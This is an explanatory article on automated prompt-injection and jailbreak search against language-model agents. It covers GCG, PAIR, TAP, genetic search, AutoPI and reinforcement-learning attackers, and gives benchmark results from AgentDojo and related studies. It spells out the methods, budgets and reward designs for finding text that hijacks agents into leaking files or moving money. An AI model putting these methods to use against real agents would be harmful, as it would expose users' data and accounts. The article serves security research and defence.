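# Automated search for prompt attacks, and whether it gets easier as models improve

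## What is an automated prompt attack?

A prompt attack is text that makes an application built on a large language model do what an attacker wants, against the wishes of its user or developer. In an automated prompt attack, a program searches for that text. It writes candidates, tries them on the application or a copy of it, keeps those that come closest to working, and writes more. People wrote the earliest attacks by hand, and skilled people still do. Many of the applications are now agents, meaning that the model can call tools that read mail, book travel or move money, so a sentence in a stranger's email can lead to an action and not only an odd reply. Many search programs now use a language model to write the candidates, so better models may write better attacks, but the models under attack are improving too.

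### Instructions and data in one stream

An email assistant might receive standing instructions from its developer, a request from the user to "summarise today's messages", and the messages themselves, which a tool fetches. The model takes a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) as input, so the software has to join these three texts. It uses a chat template, a format that puts a special marker before each part to label it as system, user or tool text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers distinguish the parts, because the same attention mechanisms process a stranger's email and the developer's rules.

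Suppose an assistant is summarizing a user's messages for the day, and one message asks it to end every summary with a remark about lighthouses. The user doesn't want this. If the assistant adds the remark, the attack has worked, and a sender with worse intentions would exploit the same weakness.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says developers err when they put their instructions and untrusted content into one prompt and then trust the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Current models, he writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary" there. In SQL injection, an older attack, text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent it by passing commands and values to the database separately. A model that only predicts the next token has no such separate channel.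 This is why he doubts, as TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports, that anyone will fix prompt injection in the same way.

That explains why a model *can* take data for instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why it often does so despite the markers. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was in force. Because the text was always the same, the probe could learn only how the markers affected the activations. They then put users' sentences from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. The probe still gave those sentences a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, which shows that how the text sounded outweighed its label.

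The same probe reading predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up a file, the command stayed the same and only its framing varied. The success rate rose from 2% when the command scored as least like user text to 70% when it scored as most like user text. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the four models the team probed, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe needs access to a model's activations, so applying the result to closed frontier models requires extrapolation.

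Researchers have not settled whether a different design could remove the weakness. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first formal measure of this separation, and every model tested scored poorly. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture by rotating the vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word has one internal form as an instruction and another as data. The modified models resisted attacks better on prompt injection benchmarks, without any dedicated safety training. However, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one vector space and nothing enforces a separation. Even if the proof holds, it leaves open how rare or how hard to find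 successful attacks could become.

### Jailbreaks and injections

Three kinds of attack on the email assistant differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to write something it was trained to refuse. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker also types into the assistant, but tries to override the developer's instructions, such as a rule that the assistant should discuss only mail. The lighthouse message is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never types into the assistant and the user is the victim.

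*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly involve content that is dangerous to the public, whereas prompt injections harm particular people by leaking their data, altering their files or sending emails they didn't intend to send.

This distinction affects how a search program can work. A jailbreaker sees every reply immediately and can try again, but the sender of a planted email usually sees nothing and so needs a copy of the system, or something like it, to practise on. An injection against an agent also has a stricter goal, since it typically has to produce a specific tool call with the correct arguments, while a jailbreak needs only the right sort of text. Most of the automated methods were first built for jailbreaks, and Hofer and colleagues had to adapt the two they tested.

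### The loop

The usual cast has three members. The target is the model or application under attack, the attacker model is a language model that writes candidate texts, and the judge is a model or program that scores how close each attempt came. Nasr and colleagues describe one loop of four steps behind most attacks of this kind. With the lighthouse message it would run like this:

1. **Propose.** The attacker model writes ten versions of the planted message.
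2. **Score.** The program puts each version into a test inbox and asks the assistant for a summary. The judge marks the result from 1 to 10.
3. **Select.** The program keeps the best two or three.
4. **Update.** The attacker model receives those survivors with their scores and the assistant's responses, and the program asks it for new versions.

Methods differ mainly in how they propose candidate attacks and what they update. Gradient methods use the target model's weights to choose token substitutions, search methods maintain a pool or tree of promising texts, and reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights. Human red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, follow the same loop by trial and reflection.

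Hofer and colleagues write the aim as an optimisation problem:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_{\theta}\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is everything the attacker cannot change (system prompt, user request, tool descriptions), $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the planted text, $C$ is the operation that embeds it in an email or document, and $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants from a target with weights $\theta$. An attacker who sees only the target's replies cannot compute the probability of $y^{*}$, so they use the judge's score instead. A graded score is more useful than a plain "no" because, when all ten versions fail, the program can still prefer one that scored 4 over nine that scored 1.

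### What the attacker knows

Nasr and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the target model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input token would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe what the system returns. Some systems return only finished text. Others also return the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, which let the attacker see when a candidate prompt has made the wanted reply a little more probable, even if the visible reply has not changed.

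Attackers also vary in how much they know about the situation, whatever their access to the model. An attacker may know the exact request that the user will make and the files in the account, or only that the victim uses some email assistant for common tasks. Small details can make little difference to an attack's success. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a fixed injection on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of simulated office and household tasks. The injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed nobody by name and in 47.7% when it named both user and model correctly. A wrong user name cut the rate to 23.2%, so an attacker who was unsure of the name did better to leave it out.

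Researchers often give their attacker far more information than a real one would have. In the tests of a defence for agents in *PIPES* (2026), the attacker model starts with the user's task, the surrounding harmless content, the place it may edit, the goal and the success criterion. After each failure it reads the agent's reasoning and proposed tool calls, along with the defence's verdicts and reasoning. It gets at most ten attempts. Researchers provide this information to make the attack adaptive, meaning tuned against the particular defence being tested. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its own models, argues that fixed attacks give a useful baseline but miss what a resourceful adversary would do after studying the defence. A success rate from an adaptive test applies to a well-informed adversary and can overstate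 the danger from an ordinary one.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Success within k attempts is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two measures can differ greatly on the same data. Hofer and colleagues used 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, ran four independent searches for each, and tried every resulting text six times. Against GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, their best method had an attack success rate of 4.7% but succeeded on 30% of the pairings within four attempts.

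That method produced universal attacks, which are single strings that the search optimises across many tasks (in the formula, by maximising a sum over cases). Texts tailored to one pairing had a similar plain success rate, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of pairings within four attempts, with their successes concentrated in a few vulnerable pairings. Universal attacks may not work on tasks outside the search. The strings for GPT-5 never worked in the travel-booking domain, which the researchers had held out.

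Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was optimised against. It matters most to attackers who cannot query their real target and have to develop the attack on another model. Hofer and colleagues took gradient-generated strings that worked on Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, and tried them unchanged on other models. On a larger Qwen model, the tailored strings succeeded 24.7% of the time and the universal ones 36.0%. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time.

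### AgentDojo

Many of these figures come from AgentDojo, for which Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated applications: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains records, such as an inbox or a list of payments, that the agent's tools can read and change, with marked places where an attacker's text can go. A user task might be to count the day's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same application gives 629 cases: 240 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in the bank.

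After each run, an ordinary program inspects the state to check, for example, whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. The designers avoided using a language model for this check because it would also have to read the injection, and text that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too. Later measurements support the choice for a simpler reason, which is that a model judge can overcount successes. Hofer and colleagues compared the judge in their search, GPT-5-mini, with AgentDojo's programs. The judge missed no real successes, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported against Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Part of the gap is by design, since the judge scores the agent's apparent intent from its first response, and an agent can attempt the attacker's task and fail. Such a judge can guide a search, but its scores should not be published as the result.

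The programs can make a model look more secure than it is. They count an attack as successful only if the model does everything the attacker wanted. One travel task requires both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal details, and GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two, scored as fully secure. A model too weak to carry out the attacker's task also looks safe. The attacks that came with the benchmark were generic phrases, so a low success rate against those alone is weak evidence of security. AgentDojo is still in use. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model to check an agent's steps, reports results on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in its data.

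### Four meanings of "easier"

A claim that prompt attacks are getting easier can mean that they take less human skill, fewer queries or less money, or that they succeed more often against the current target, and any of these can be true without the others.

Skill is the hardest to measure. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of its scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This suggests that expertise still helped in 2025, although comparing hundreds of people with one program is uneven. Automation also shifts the skill from wording an attack to building the search and its scoring, which can be reused. Hofer and colleagues, for example, started from other people's code for both of their methods.

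Attacks vary enormously in how many queries they use. The gradient method GCG, in its original form, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in total, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. The attacker in *PIPES* gets ten tries. These counts don't determine the financial cost, because a query to a small model on one's own hardware may cost almost nothing, while each proposal from a frontier attacker model has a price. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, a tree search with GPT-5 as the attacker model took about 0.6 hours per run, and GCG about 1.5 hours on a single H200, a data-centre graphics processor. The cost of the tree search includes the calls to GPT-5 as well as processor time.

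Success depends on the target as much as on the attack. The same tree search, with the same attacker model, succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B and under 5% against GPT-5. If the target improves faster than the search, an attacker could therefore fail more often than a year earlier, even while needing less skill, fewer queries and less money.

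## How does a program search for an injection that works?

The best-known gradient method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to jailbreak the chatbots of that year. It now serves mostly as a baseline, but the later methods are easier to follow if you know how GCG works and how much compute it needs.

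### Swapping tokens by gradient

GCG adds a short block of tokens to a request, 20 of them in the original experiments, and adjusts the block until the target becomes likely to give a reply that the attacker chose in advance. The quantity it minimises, called the loss, is the negative log-probability of that reply:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(x^{*}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{*}_{n+1:n+i-1}\big)$$

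Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the adjustable block, and $x^{*}$ is the $H$ tokens of the wanted reply. A model predicts one token at a time, so the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the wanted reply.

Suppose the attacker wants the email assistant's summary to open with "Lighthouses are", and suppose each word is one token. If the model assigns "Lighthouses" a probability of 0.02 and then "are" a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. A swap that raises those probabilities to 0.04 and 0.6 raises the pair's probability to 0.024 and lowers the loss to 3.73. The assistant would still almost never open with those words, but the program can use the lower loss to identify the swap as an improvement.

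The search can target just the opening of a reply. Zou and colleagues targeted the first words of a compliant answer, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. Targeting a complete answer would have limited the search to one wording when many would work.

One step of the search runs as follows:

1. The program runs the target on the current text and computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 adjustable positions. This gives a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which estimates how the loss would change if that token stood there.
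2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random, makes each one in a separate copy of the text, and runs the target on every copy to get the true loss.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss and starts the next step from there.

The third step is necessary because the gradient estimates are often wrong. A gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a much larger change. The first two steps save work. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 640,000 possible single swaps, and testing all of them would take 1,250 times as many runs as testing 512.

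Even so, 500 steps of 512 candidates take 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 1.8 hours per request on an A100 graphics processor and used 72 GB of its memory. An attacker with such a machine can run this search, but only against a model whose weights are available.

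Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there. GCG made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output an exact target string for 88% of the strings tested, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, the figures were 57% and 3%. Both methods use gradients, so the comparison shows the benefit of searching all positions at once but doesn't measure how much the gradient helps.

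To find a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over several requests and picks the swap that lowers the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. On Llama-2, a suffix optimised over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Surprisingly, this was better than tailoring a suffix to each request: when each suffix was optimised for a single request, 56% worked on that request. The results for agents below show the same pattern.

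In 2023, the suffixes also transferred to models they hadn't been optimised on. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and counted a request as broken if at least one of several suffixes worked. By that count, they broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Transfer rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, even though the loss on the source models kept falling, which suggests that the later swaps exploited quirks of those models. When Chao and colleagues tried GCG suffixes from Vicuna on a later version of GPT-4, only 4% worked.

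### Rewriting by a language model

GCG suffixes look like noise, so a filter that rejects improbable text can stop most of them. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method by Chao and colleagues, produces ordinary sentences because a language model writes them. In their test, such a filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but cut PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

PAIR runs the basic loop with one candidate at a time. The attacker model starts from a goal, some general advice on approaches and a few examples. After each failure, the candidate, reply and score go into its conversation history, and it must write a short assessment of how to improve before writing its next candidate. The target has no memory of earlier attempts. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples from the instructions, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessment instead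 lowered it to 87%.

An attacker with 90 queries could use them for one long conversation or many short ones. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came in the first or second round, with diminishing returns after that. In conversations beyond 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They settled on 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds. With Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, successful searches against Vicuna took 10 queries on average. An average search took 34 seconds and cost about three cents. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, 4% to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2.

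*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns PAIR's chain into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving candidate. The judge discards any that have drifted from the goal, and the program sends the rest to the target. The judge then scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring candidates go on to the next round. The search runs for up to ten rounds.

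Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries to the target, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with 47.1. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one part of TAP at a time. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times to compensate. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. The check saves queries, and it also keeps high-scoring off-topic candidates from filling all ten places and pushing out the useful ones.

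TAP sometimes needs more queries than PAIR to achieve its higher success rate. With these settings, a TAP search can use up to 340 queries if every attempt fails, while PAIR's limit is 90. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests, compared with 24% for PAIR, but it used an average of 116.2 queries, compared with 55 for PAIR.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method and model. Mehrotra and colleagues report a 54% success rate for GCG on Llama-2, taken from an early version of Chao and colleagues' paper. The July 2024 version of that paper, which uses a different set of requests and a stricter judge, reports 2%. The 54% figure is far above TAP's 4% on the same model, but the 2% figure is no better than PAIR's.

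### Two rounds of a small tree

The lighthouse message illustrates how a tree search uses model calls. The search tries to make the email assistant add a remark about lighthouses to its summary. It writes three variations of each candidate and keeps the best two.

In round one, the attacker model writes three messages. The first is a plain request for the remark, and the second puts the request in the sign-off of a coastal newsletter. The third asks for a fact about ferries, which is off topic, so the judge removes it at the topic check. The program plants each of the other two in the test inbox and asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant ignores the plain request, and the judge scores that message 2. With the newsletter, the assistant reports that it asks for a remark about lighthouses but doesn't make the remark, and the judge scores that message 4. Both messages stay in the tree,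 which has room for two.

In round two, the attacker model receives each survivor with its score and the assistant's summary, and writes three variations of each. The judge removes one of the six as off-topic. Four of the remaining five fail. The fifth, a reworked newsletter, gets the assistant to end its summary with a sentence about lighthouses, so the search stops.

| | Attacker model writes | Judge checks topic | Target replies | Judge scores | All calls |
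|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Round two | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 32 |

A paper would normally report that this attack succeeded in seven queries, because the usual measure counts only queries to the target. The search used 32 model calls in total. If the target is an agent, even 32 is too low, since the agent may need several model calls to produce one reply as it reads mail and uses its tools. The number of queries to the target is still the right measure of how visible the attack would be to whoever runs the target.

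### Breeding candidates

Genetic search is modeled on natural selection. The program scores a population of candidates, then makes new ones from the best by joining part of one to part of another (crossover) and changing some pieces at random (mutation). Genetic search needs only the scores, so it works on black-box targets. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes an early version by Lapid and colleagues as a black-box counterpart to GCG with the same weakness, which is that the results included unreadable text that a filter could easily block.

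Random changes to tokens mostly produce nonsense. If a language model proposes the changes instead, for example by rephrasing one sentence or merging two candidates into one coherent message, nearly all the results are at least readable. Yu and colleagues built a generator of this kind in 2023. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that this generator has to start from jailbreaks that already work, while TAP can start from the request alone.

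The two families are similar. TAP also keeps a population, varies it with a language model and selects by score, but each of its candidates has a single parent. Crossover would help if one lighthouse message had a better opening and another placed the request better. TAP would have to find both improvements within a single line of descent.

### Gradients against rewriting on agents

All of these results concern attempts to get forbidden answers from chatbots. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG and TAP under the same conditions against tool-using agents. They used 80 pairings from AgentDojo, matching five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of its four applications. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP had an attack success rate of 45.2%, compared with 24.1% for universal GCG.

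GCG did worse than TAP despite testing far more candidates. It placed 15 adjustable tokens on each side of the attacker's plainly stated goal and ran for 800 steps of 256 candidates, or 204,800 evaluations. TAP started three trees with three variations per candidate, kept at most eight candidates, and stopped after five rounds. TAP was also faster, and the difference was larger for universal attacks, which took about 2.4 hours per run with TAP and about 21.9 with GCG.

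Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to instability in GCG's optimisation at realistic budgets. The loss varies very unevenly with the tokens, so a search that makes one swap at a time can easily get stuck where no nearby swap helps, even though a much better text exists far away. A language model can reach that text in a single rewrite. The researchers also ran a control in which the program chose its candidate swaps at random instead of using the gradient. On two of the four applications, this version succeeded about 33% of the time, against about 25% for ordinary GCG. The exact testing of candidates therefore seems to account for most of GCG's success, and seeing the target's gradients seems to help an attacker little. The test used one small model, but the researchers cite a similar finding for jailbreaks.

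Part of the gap may also come from what each method optimises for. GCG cannot optimise directly for the agent sending the email, so it optimises for a target text that stands in for the action. When the researchers used the exact tool call as the target, GCG succeeded about 5% of the time on a reduced test set. Using a sentence in which the agent agrees to act raised this to about 13%, but an agent can agree and then fail to act. TAP's judge overcounts successes, but it evaluates the agent's actual response, including any tool calls.

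The comparison is confounded because TAP used GPT-5 to write its candidates. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's lead narrowed for tailored attacks and reversed for universal ones. This suggests that rewriting beats gradient search on agents when the attacker model is good enough. TAP did best in the Slack application, where tailored attacks succeeded about 67% of the time, but a bare instruction with no optimisation worked there about a quarter of the time. In the office workspace, universal GCG matched or beat TAP.

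The universal attacks were templates with a slot for the attacker's goal, optimised on 18 pairings from three applications. On Qwen3-4B they slightly outperformed the tailored attacks for both methods, with 45.2% against 44.6% for TAP and 24.1% against 23.0% for GCG. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising over many tasks helps the search avoid getting stuck, as it might on a single task. The search had not used the travel application, but TAP's templates worked almost as well there on Qwen3-4B as elsewhere.

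### Why attacks from small models fail on GPT-5

The GCG strings from Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they often worked on other Qwen models. Even on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, tailored strings succeeded 24.4% of the time and universal strings 29.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable than the other non-Qwen models, with universal strings succeeding 7.7% of the time. These rates overstate the attack's overall success because the researchers tested only strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

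Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the strings worked on a model nearly sixty times larger from the same developer. Hofer and colleagues think differences in architecture and training matter more. The injections that TAP found on each target suggest another reason. Qwen3-4B often complied on the first attempt with a message that simply claimed authority. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims and carried on with the user's task. The few messages that succeeded against it resembled material the task would normally involve, so the attacker's action looked like part of the task. GPT-5 also often requested more details from the user before acting, which stops an attack that depends on the user not being consulted. Since blunt messages already get the maximum score on Qwen3-4B, the scoring doesn't steer a search on that model toward subtler ones.

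Hofer and colleagues did not test whether TAP's readable messages transfer from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, which is an important gap. They tested transfer between models only with GCG strings, all from a single source model. In older tests, readable text transferred better. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 20 of 49 TAP jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4o, whereas none of 50 GCG suffixes did. There is also some evidence that readable text transfers poorly. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had beaten a Qwen model failed on every closed model. For now, an attacker probably needs to search against GPT-5 itself to break it.

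### Searching a catalogue of techniques

A search that follows its best score tends to keep using whatever worked first. That suits an attacker, but a developer who trains a model on the results may teach it to resist one trick and leave it vulnerable to others. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test that shows how much a general search can miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use only one particular technique.

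Their program, AutoPI, therefore works through a catalogue called PIAtlas. It sorts injections by how the text is built, regardless of its goal or where the attacker plants it. The version they used has six broad classes, such as social engineering and obfuscation, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

For each scenario, AutoPI can try a fixed opening attack (a seed), explore, or exploit. When it explores, an attacker model reads the definition of each sub-technique in turn and writes one short line that uses it. When it exploits, the attacker model rewrites lines that failed. A judge helps only with the rewriting. It reads what the agent did, picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list, and adds one factual sentence. For example, if the assistant treated a lighthouse line as content to summarise, the judge would report that, and the attacker model would rewrite the line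 using the same sub-technique. The judge doesn't affect which technique comes next, because Damianakis and Psounis fixed that order in advance and put the techniques they thought most promising near the front. The attacker model also sees the document around the planted line so that it can match the style.

They call this threat model deliberately permissive. The attacker knows the user's exact task, and after every attempt it learns from the benchmark's own checker whether the attempt worked.

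The main test used a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 scenarios. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, was the target, the attacker and the judge. The search stopped at the first success in each scenario, so the success rates here are the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within the attempt limit.

| Strategy | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
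|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Seed, then every sub-technique once | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| The same, plus three rewrites of each failed line | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Seed, then up to 600 rewrites of it | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

Rewriting a good seed breaks far more scenarios than sweeping the catalogue. The sweep uses much of its budget on poor techniques, and 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never appeared in any of its successes. The sweep's successes are more varied, though. Three rival programs covered at most 22 techniques each, although one broke about twice as many scenarios. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because the catalogue that guides its search also defines the score. Damianakis and Psounis had a separate model label every successful text without showing it which program had produced the text. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead shrank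 to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the best rival.

A sweep is also useful when there is no good seed. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark, AgentDojo's seed broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts each, rewriting that seed broke 12 scenarios and the sweep with rewrites broke 14, too small a difference to conclude much about which method is better.

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted Anthropic model, Damianakis and Psounis report a success rate 20 to 50% higher than that of recent rivals, but the difference is only one or two scenarios. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios where two rivals each succeeded in 5, and in 6 of 57 where a third succeeded in 4. The fixed seed alone succeeded in 4 of the 97, so up to 528 further attempts per scenario added only two. These results are stronger evidence of the target's resistance than of any difference between the attackers.

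AutoPI doesn't yet combine techniques on purpose. It requests one sub-technique per line because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The 132 sub-techniques make 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. AutoPI took about 0.6 seconds of processor time per attempt, so trying every pair would take nearly an hour and a half for each scenario. Even so, the labelling model found an average of 2.1 sub-techniques in each successful line from the sweep and five or six in each successful line from the rivals, and a typical hand-written injection uses three techniques from two classes. Combining seems to help, but these results don't show how much, because the rivals differ from AutoPI in several other ways.

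One of those differences is that Climbing the Hill, the rival with the highest success rate, uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning before the test began. It broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on the first attempt, about as many as AutoPI's sweep and rewrites broke with up to 529 attempts. It broke 84.1% when it used the same total computation as that AutoPI run, including an estimate for training the attacker model.

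## What changes when the attacker model is trained by reinforcement learning?

A tree search like TAP leaves the attacker model unchanged. It keeps information about a target only in the prompts, and the program discards that information before the next case. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights to make texts like the successful ones more probable, so the model carries over what it learned from earlier cases. The attacker model in Climbing the Hill was trained this way, which helps explain its success on first attempts.

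In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using the same small attacker model, Qwen3-4B. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They trained their attacker on 100 question-answering cases and tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which were not used in training. With a single attempt per case, the trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time on average. TAP succeeded 11% of the time with 48 queries per case, and PAIR succeeded 16% of the time with 44. Training took 15,000 queries, or about nine for each of the 1,700 test cases.

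Two aspects of the experiment make the trained attacker look stronger than it is. TAP depends heavily on a good attacker model, and a model with 4 billion parameters is weak. The attacks also only had to change what the target wrote, for example by adding an advertisement, and a model judged whether they had worked.

### An attack as a series of choices

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) treats the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task that an agent carries out step by step. The state is the information the attacker model has when it picks a token. In the lighthouse example, this consists of the goal $g$ (a remark about lighthouses), the context $c$ (the user wants a summary of today's messages) and the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches a length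 limit, which was 30 tokens in the paper's experiments. The program plants the finished text $x$, runs the assistant and computes a reward $R$ only after the episode ends.

$$s_t = (g, c, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}), \qquad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid g, c)}\big[R(x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_{\theta}$ is the attacker model with weights $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over the texts it might write. Training adjusts the weights so that the model writes good texts on average, whereas a search tries to find the single best text. If that average covers many goals and contexts, training produces a general attacker, but if it covers only one goal and context, training is just a compute-intensive search for one attack.

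### When every attempt fails

Chen, Yin and their colleagues all use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each case, the attacker model writes a group of texts, and the program works out how much better or worse each one did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}$$

Training makes texts with a positive advantage $\hat{A}_i$ more probable and texts with a negative one less probable. Suppose the model writes eight lighthouse messages, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one works, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful message has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When only one text in a thousand works,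 more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called RL-Hammer. In that work, an attacker trained with plain GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an undefended open model, but almost never against better-defended models. Training on the easy model first didn't help, because the attacker learned tricks that worked only on that model.

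Training the attacker on an easy and a hard target at once, with partial reward for beating just one of them, did help. The attacker learns from its successes against the easy target, and some of what it learns also works on the hard one. Against GPT-4o, an attacker trained only on the easy target never succeeded, while one trained on both succeeded 98% of the time.

Yin and colleagues found that the attacker can also get stuck when only a few texts have worked. It starts copying them, its attempts become nearly identical, and it stops discovering anything new. Their program adds a bonus for variety while successes are rare, and gives each rare success up to five times its normal weight. With neither change, single attempts succeeded 5% of the time on average. The extra weight alone raised this to 9%, the variety bonus alone to 57%, and both together to 87%.

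### Learning from comparisons

AutoInject, the program by Chen and colleagues, gets a signal from failures by comparing them. Its attacker is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its reward has three parts:

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

The first term rewards carrying out the attacker's goal ($\alpha = 0.7$). The second rewards also completing the user's task ($\beta = 0.3$), since a user who gets the expected summary has less reason to look for a problem. For the third, GPT-4o-mini is given the new text and the best one so far, generates reasoning about which is more likely to work, and outputs 1 or 0. The program uses the probability of a 1 as the score $r^{\text{pref}}$, so two failed attacks can earn different rewards.

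GPT-4o-mini isn't given the target's response, so its preference score only estimates what should work. The weight on this score, $\gamma$, starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 by the time half the queries are used. At the start, a message that fails but leaves the user's task intact and has a preference score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.02, while a message that succeeds but spoils the user's task and has a score of 0.3 gets 0.94. In the second half of the search, the same two messages would get 0.39 and 0.73.

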